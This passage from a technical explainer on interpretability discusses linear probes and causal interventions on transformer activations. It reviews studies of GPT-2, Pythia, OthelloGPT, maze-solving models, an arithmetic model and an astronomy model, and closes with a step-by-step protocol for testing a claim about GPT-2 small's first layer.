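| 9 | 0.2721 | 53.4 | 56.9 |
| 10 | 0.2475 | 79.2 | 52.7 |
| 11 | 0.0188 | 93.2 | 50.0 |

Layers 5 and 11 have almost the same estimate, but none of the predictions from layer 5 are correct, while 93.2% of those from layer 11 are correct in the familiar case. A vector must contain at least about 3 bits of information about the answer to predict 13 equally common answers with 93% accuracy. The estimate for layer 11, the last layer, therefore can't be measuring that information.

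The method gives a high value if texts with similar stream vectors also have similar embeddings for the next token. If all the vectors in the last layer shared a large common component, they would look alike and the estimate would fall toward zero, even though a linear probe could ignore that component. This may or may not be the cause here, but the decline is not evidence that a probe would find less.

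The accuracies are more informative. From layer 9 to layer 11, accuracy rose by 40 points in the familiar case and fell by 7 points in the others. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from general features to memorized patterns. That is plausible for this fine-tuned model, but a single artificial task is weak evidence.

### Do late layers remove or strengthen?

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes that models process text in four overlapping stages. Early layers join nearby tokens, the next ones build features, later ones turn these into predictions, and the last ones sharpen the result by removing features no longer needed. The proposal is based partly on experiments that deleted single layers or swapped neighboring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Changing the middle layers did little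 harm, but changing the first layer was catastrophic.

The evidence for sharpening comes from MLP neurons. Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes or suppresses. Neurons that strongly promote a few tokens appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85% of its depth, while neurons that suppress a few tokens are most common in the last layers.

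This doesn't show that the last layers erase early information. A neuron that lowers the logit of " Paris" may be correcting the current prediction without removing anything an early layer wrote. "Sharpening" doesn't always describe the final layers either, since predictions read with the logit lens became less certain there in some Pythia models.

A later study places most of the removal earlier in the network. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared each layer's output with the stream vector that the layer adds it to. Their main results are for Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school math problems. After the earliest layers, the outputs in the first half of the network tended to point against the stream, which suggests removal. This changed abruptly around the middle, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already there. Their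 outputs were also much smaller relative to the stream, except in the last few layers.

This measure is coarse, because a layer's output can oppose the stream overall while leaving a particular signal intact. It also doesn't detect new information at right angles to the stream. The difference from Lad and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, since the last few layers are an exception in both studies. GELU-4L can't settle the disagreement because its pattern is too different, with removal happening mainly in the third of four layers.

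Csordás and colleagues also tested the effect of skipping layers. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on the computations at later tokens, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction and adds little that later tokens use.

Information written by the early layers can still be useful past the middle of the network, because later tokens may depend on it even if they need nothing that the late layers added. In GPT-2 small, the copy-suppression head in layer 10 matches predictions against earlier tokens in the text, using the first MLP's representation of those tokens. The head couldn't work if the model erased all token identity halfway through.

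### Telling the explanations apart

The shape of a probe's accuracy curve usually allows several explanations, and additional measurements can separate them:

| Pattern | Possible explanation | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls, even with a new probe at each layer | A later component erased the information | Find components that write against the probe's direction, stop them from reading the early output, and retrain the probe |
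| | Other outputs now vary along the same directions | Probe the recorded outputs of single components, or several layers together |
| | The information is now in a nonlinear form | Train a small nonlinear probe, with a control task |
| Accuracy falls and then recovers | The form changed and then changed back | Train a nonlinear probe at the lowest point |
| | Attention brought the information in again from other positions (not possible for the current token in a model with a causal mask, beyond what context predicts) | Block attention to other positions between the lowest point and the recovery |
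| An old probe fails at a later layer, but a new one succeeds | The average or the scale of the vectors changed | Match the mean and length to those of the old layer, and test the old probe again |
| | The information moved to other directions | Fit a linear map from the later layer to the earlier one on separate data, then apply the old probe |
| | The new probe relies on a different, correlated property | Test both probes on data where the two properties disagree |

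## Does the model use what a probe finds in an early layer?

A linear probe can accurately detect a property at an early layer even if no later layer uses that property. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change an activation while the model runs and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Some of these causal interventions support much stronger claims than others.

### Removing, moving and swapping

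Suppose a probe reads a property along a direction w of length 1, so that w·x is its reading of the stream vector x. There are three common ways to change that reading:

`remove: x' = x − (w·x − m) w`

`move: x' = x + α w`

`swap: x' = x + (w·x_donor − w·x) w`

Here m is the average reading over many texts, α is the size of the step, and x_donor is the vector from a run on another input, called the donor. A swap can also replace the whole vector, or only the keys and values that a later head computes from it.

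| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | a linear probe can recover the property | whether any later component reads it |
| Removing | the model needs something along this direction | whether it needs the property or something correlated with it |
| Moving | the direction can push the output toward a predicted answer | whether the model relies on it at the values that occur on real inputs |
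| Swapping | the donor's value is enough to produce the donor's answer | whether some other difference between the two inputs had this effect |

The tests get stronger down the table because their predictions get more specific. If the model uses what the probe found, removing it should make the model do worse, but almost any damage could do that. Moving or swapping it should produce a particular new answer, which few kinds of damage would produce. A swap also uses a value from a real input, whereas a large α can push the vector far outside its normal range.

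Negative results are harder to interpret. Suppose a vector stores a property s on two coordinates, as (s, s), and the probe reads only the first while a later head reads only the second. Then none of the three interventions along the probe's direction has any effect, even though the model uses the property.

Swapping whole vectors also provides little information at the very start of the network. In GPT-2 small, replacing the vector at `resid_pre_0` with one from the same position in another text is the same as changing the input token at that position. The output will often change, but this doesn't show which property of the token mattered.

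### Arithmetic steps that the output doesn't read

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, probes found quantities that looked like the steps of a calculation, but a swap showed that the output didn't read them from where the probes found them. Darade and Thorat trained ten-layer transformers, with about 18 million weights in their layers, to give one digit of a number N written in base B. D is the position of the digit, counted from 0 on the right:

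`answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B`

For N = 200, B = 6 and D = 1, the steps are B^D = 6, then 200/6 = 33.3, rounded down to 33, and then 33 mod 6 = 3. This matches the middle digit of 532, which is 200 in base 6. Three networks trained from different random starting weights averaged 99.83% accuracy on pairs of N and B that were not in their training data.

The prompt gives N, B and D in that order, followed by a marker after which the model writes its answer. The token for D can therefore receive information about N and B through attention. Linear regressions recovered the steps as follows:

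| Quantity | Best R² | Where | R² from the raw numbers N, B and D | Share of the gap that training closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 1.00 | D token, layer 0 | 0.25 | 98% (layer 0) |
| N/B^D, before and after rounding down | 0.96 | D token, layer 2 | 0.50 | 33% (layer 6) |
| The answer | 0.94 | first answer digit, layer 9 | 0.33 | 89% (layer 9) |

The gap in the last column is 1 minus an untrained network's R². For the division step, training closed at most a third of this gap, so much of the probe's success at the D token came from the architecture and the data.

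The perfect score for B^D is also weaker evidence than it looks. The probing data for each network contained only ten bases, and the same combinations of B and D could occur in both the training and test parts. A probe could therefore memorize the value for each combination. Such memorization might also help explain why probes did so well on untrained networks.

Still, the order of the layers fits a calculation in stages, with the power first, the division next and the answer last. If the output positions use these results, they have to get them from the D token through attention. Darade and Thorat first blocked that attention. Accuracy was 99.75% when they blocked it in layers 4 to 9, 91.04% in layers 2 to 9, and 35.06% in layers 1 to 9.

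Attention in layer 1 reads the residual stream after layer 0, so the output depends heavily on the information at the D token at that point. But B^D and the quotients can already be decoded there, so this test can't show whether the output depends on one of them or just on D itself.

The swap could tell them apart. For questions that a model answered correctly, Darade and Thorat replaced the D token's keys and values with those from a donor prompt. Only the output positions received the replacements, and the stream at the D token stayed as it was. Each donor had a different correct answer and differed from the original prompt in one number:

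| Number that differs in the donor | Model gives the original answer | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

If the output positions read the quotient from the D token, donors with a different N would have supplied a different quotient and changed the answer, but none did. The same test rules out B^D, which changes with B whenever D is above 0. The digit's position is therefore the only information the output positions use from this token to produce the answer.

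These swaps covered all layers. Swapping in layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer 67.63% of the time on average (43% to 81% in individual networks), so later layers also pass on some of the information about D.

A search for a small set of attention connections sufficient for the task also supported this. Networks that kept about a fifth of the candidate connections still got 93.40% of answers right, and these connections brought N, B and D to the output mostly by separate routes. The output positions may divide and round down once they have all three numbers, but the study doesn't examine how they combine the numbers.

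Darade and Thorat point out that a transformer applies the same weights at every position, which may explain why the D token holds quantities that nothing reads from it. A computation that is useful at the output may also run at the D token, where it leaves a decodable result that has no effect.

### Editing the board in OthelloGPT

Interventions on OthelloGPT had the opposite outcome. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained this eight-layer model to continue lists of Othello moves. It mostly studied a version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, whose top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Nonlinear probes could read the board from the stream, and the interventions tested whether the model used this board to choose legal moves.

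They picked a square and used gradient descent to adjust the activation at the latest move until the probe's output for that square changed to the opposite color. They then compared the model's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting missing legal moves and illegal predictions as errors. As a baseline, they scored the model's original predictions against the altered board.

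In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg repeated the test with linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty". They changed a square from "yours" to "mine" without gradient descent, by adding the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream.

| Study | Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
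|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | flip a disc, board reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | flip a disc, board unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg | flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg | remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable boards are the more demanding test, because the model can't have learned the right moves for them from its training games. The results are strong evidence that the board reading affects the predictions, but other things may affect them too. Late in the game, the right moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the model also has a simpler way of finding them. Edits still worked at that stage, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

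The location of the edits matters for early layers, because Li and colleagues got their best results by editing after the fourth layer and again after every later one. In one of their examples, the first edit flipped a disc, the next layer flipped it back, and the change lasted only after repeated edits. Later layers can still attend to the earlier moves, whose activations the edits leave unchanged.

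Starting the edits at an earlier layer made the results worse, probably because the model had not yet computed the board reliably. Editing only the last layers changed the probe's reading but left too few layers to compute new moves from the edited board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also had to edit several layers. These experiments show that the model uses the board in its middle layers, but they don't show that it uses what a probe reads after the first layer.

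The linear probes found much of the board early. Their accuracy rose from 90.9% at the first of eight measuring points to 99.6% at the seventh. The first point is presumably after layer 0, because the embedding sum contains only the latest move and its position, too little for such a high score.

First-layer attention explains part of this early success. A square is empty if nobody has played there, and each token names the square played, so heads in the first layer can copy this information from all earlier positions. When the test was only to tell "empty" from "not empty", accuracy rose from 76.8% at `resid_pre_0` to 98.9% at `resid_mid_0`, before any MLP had acted. The weights are consistent with this explanation. For each square, the researchers took the first-layer head whose output for that move best matched the probe, and the cosine similarity between that output and the "empty" direction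 averaged −0.862. The similarity is negative because the heads evidently write "played", which the probe reads as "not empty".

Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, retrained the model on 5 million games and found that a well-chosen edit in one layer can be enough. Baldwin also used a probe that read the next player's color with over 99% accuracy, and in one example reversed that color right after the first layer. The board reading didn't change at once, but over the following layers it became roughly that of a game with the colors reversed. The predicted moves mostly fitted the new player, though two were illegal. In this example, later layers used an early direction to compute the board state.

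Baldwin also replaced the entire stream vector with one computed from the board of a different game, about 28,000 times. Replacements after the fourth and fifth layers gave the fewest errors, whereas probe accuracy peaked at the sixth. When the replacement came too early, the board mostly reverted to the real game's. So the layer where a probe works best isn't necessarily the best place to intervene.

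Edits can also change more than the researcher intended. Flipping the corner square A1 in one game also flipped its neighbor B2, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlap. In another model, trained on games in which each player preferred one corner of the board, probes identified the preferred corner with up to 99% accuracy. But Baldwin could not fully reverse the preference by moving the activation along the probe's direction, and the attempt also altered the board reading. Probes on a model trained without such preferences reached 93%, since a player's past moves reveal the favorite corner.

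### A whole maze in one vector

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, decoded an entire maze from a single vector. They trained a 12-layer model with 9.6 million parameters to solve mazes written as text. Each prompt lists the open connections between neighboring cells in random order, then the start and the goal. After a marker, the model writes the shortest path.

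At that marker, the researchers trained a separate linear probe for each of the four possible walls around every cell. The probes reconstructed most of each maze from one stream vector, though they missed some walls and added others that weren't there. They worked best at layer 2, very early in the network. No single token in the prompt describes more than a tiny part of the maze, so attention must already have collected the connections from the whole list by that layer.

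But the study didn't test whether the model uses this map to find the path. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call their analysis of the attention heads correlational and leave interventions to future work. The project's poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, lists the causal role of these structures as an open question.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the model uses the map. During training, the probes became more accurate as the model got better at solving mazes, and a smaller model that only had to follow paths without forks didn't develop such a map. However, both patterns would also occur if the map were an unused by-product of learning the task.

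The model's mistakes suggest that if it uses the map, it does so imperfectly. On six-by-six mazes of a type it was trained on, 99.2% of its paths reached the goal, but only 84.0% crossed no walls, so at least 15% reached the goal by going through a wall. The map may be wrong in those places, or the model may fail to use it.

Spies and others studied this question again in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), this time with sparse autoencoders. According to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), a later paper on mazes and language models, they showed that maze transformers form internal models with a causal role. This makes it more plausible that the earlier model used its map. It doesn't show that the model used the directions the wall probes found, because an autoencoder may find different ones.

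### Why an erased property can come back

Later layers can undo an intervention made in an early layer. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly this can happen in AION-1, a model with 12 layers and about 300 million parameters. The model receives nine tokens for measurements of a galaxy, such as its brightness, and 576 tokens for its image. A small network trained on AION-1's output predicts redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance.

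One property that helps with this is how far the galaxy's light spreads out. After the first layer, a linear probe on the average of all token vectors predicted this spread with an R² of 0.903. The researchers then erased the spread from that layer's output, which reduced R² to 0. Right after the next attention block, R² was back to 0.909, almost the same as the 0.912 they measured there without erasure.

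Such a return has two main explanations. The first is that the information may still have been present at individual positions. Suppose two tokens hold s and −s. Their average is 0, so a probe on the average finds nothing. If attention gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the output is 0.5s, and a probe can read s again. In a language model, a property can return even more simply if a researcher erases it at only one token, because later heads can copy it from tokens that still have it.

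Alternatively, the vector may have stored the information in a nonlinear form, as in the XOR example. Linear erasure doesn't remove information stored this way, and a later layer can make it linear again. In AION-1, no MLP acted between the two measurements, but attention could have done this because it is also nonlinear, with weights that depend on the vectors it receives.

In a language model, we could separate these explanations by erasing the property at one position and then blocking that position's attention to all others. If the property still returns, the edited vector must still have contained it, and if it doesn't, other positions probably supplied it. Blocking is unnecessary when the property is the current token's identity and the model has a causal mask, because other positions can then supply only what can be predicted from context.

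Erasing a property can have a lasting effect even if the property returns. In AION-1, erasing spread after the first layer lowered the R² of a redshift probe at the end of the network by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for a control erasure based on shuffled labels. The version that came back apparently didn't fully replace what was erased. An experiment on the input also showed that the model uses spread. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each image with a compact point of light of the same brightness, R² for the redshift predictions fell from 0.931 to 0.556.

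Their results for single heads suggest that probes are a poor way to decide which component matters. The first-layer head that gave the best probe results for spread had an R² of 0.767. Removing its output changed the R² of the redshift predictions by less than 0.002, presumably because the other 11 heads together still gave 0.771 for spread. Another head gave poor probe results for every property they tried that might explain its role, but removing it lowered the redshift R² by 0.052, far more than removing any other head in that layer.

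### An answer that the output can't express yet

A probe can also easily find information that the model's output doesn't show. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) followed this gap through the training of several Pythia models. It probed the last layer, so "early" here means early in training, not early in the network.

One task was to continue phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", where " are" is right and " is" is wrong. The model's choice depends only on the sign of

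`h · (w_are − w_is)`

where h is the final vector, after the last normalization, and the two w's are rows of the unembedding matrix. A probe trained to tell singular from plural subjects can choose any direction. If h contains the subject's number along a direction perpendicular to w_are − w_is, the probe reads it perfectly while the model's choice ignores it.

This is close to what happened in Pythia 6.9B. After 512 training steps, about 0.4% of the total, the probe was almost always right, but the model's own choices were still at chance. They were also at chance when the researchers combined the same vectors with unembedding matrices from other stages of training, leaving out the final one. Probes given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance as well, so the tokens alone weren't enough to predict the answer.

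In ordinary text prediction, part of the delay came from the unembedding matrix. When He and colleagues applied the matrix from step 1000 of Pythia 1B to vectors from step 256, the average loss fell by 1.50 nats per token, or about 2.2 bits. They also trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of this matrix. On a simpler task, the gap between probe and output took until step 2048 to close with a quarter of the usual rate, compared with step 1024 in the other runs.

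The same mismatch can occur between layers of a fully trained model. A probe at layer 0 is trained on labeled examples and can use any direction in the activations, but a later head can only use directions that its query, key and value matrices pick up.

### Testing a claim about an early layer

Suppose we want to show that GPT-2 small represents the number of a subject in its first layer and uses it to choose the verb. "The keys to the cabinet" would again be a suitable prompt, with "The key to the cabinet" as a donor. A sound test could go like this:

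1. **State the claim.** Name the property, the token, the measuring point and the output that should change. Here these are the subject's number, " keys", `resid_post_0` and the choice between " are" and " is". Check that the model normally chooses the right verb, since otherwise there is no behavior to explain.
2. **Probe before and after the layer.** At `resid_pre_0`, a probe can only show that the embedding table separates singular from plural nouns. A claim about the first layer needs a gain at `resid_mid_0` or `resid_post_0`, or evidence that later layers use the form in which the first layer writes the property.
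3. **Hold out whole nouns.** Train the probe on some nouns and test it on others, and compare it with the token-only baseline and a suitable control task.
4. **Swap along the probe's direction.** Replace the reading at " keys" with the one from " key" and let the rest of the model run. The model should now prefer " is".
5. **Add controls.** A donor with another plural noun, such as " doors", should leave the choice at " are". So should a change of the same size in a random direction.
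6. **Swap the whole vector.** If this changes the verb but the swap along the direction doesn't, the model probably reads number in some other form. If neither works, heads in layer 0 may already have copied the number from " keys" to later tokens, out of reach of the intervention.
7. **Look for a return.** Train new probes after each later block of the edited run. If the original number comes back, edit the other positions too, or block attention to them, before concluding that the model doesn't use it.
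8. **Trace the route.** Swap only the keys and values that one later head computes from " keys". Use donors that differ in number alone and donors that differ only in the noun, as in the base-digit study.

Each step needs many sentence pairs, because an intervention that works on one prompt may depend on the particular words. If only the first three steps succeed, we can claim that grammatical number is linearly decodable at that point in GPT-2 small and, if the score rose, that the layer made it easier to read. We can claim that the model uses number there only if the swap in step 4 changes the verb and the controls in step 5 don't.
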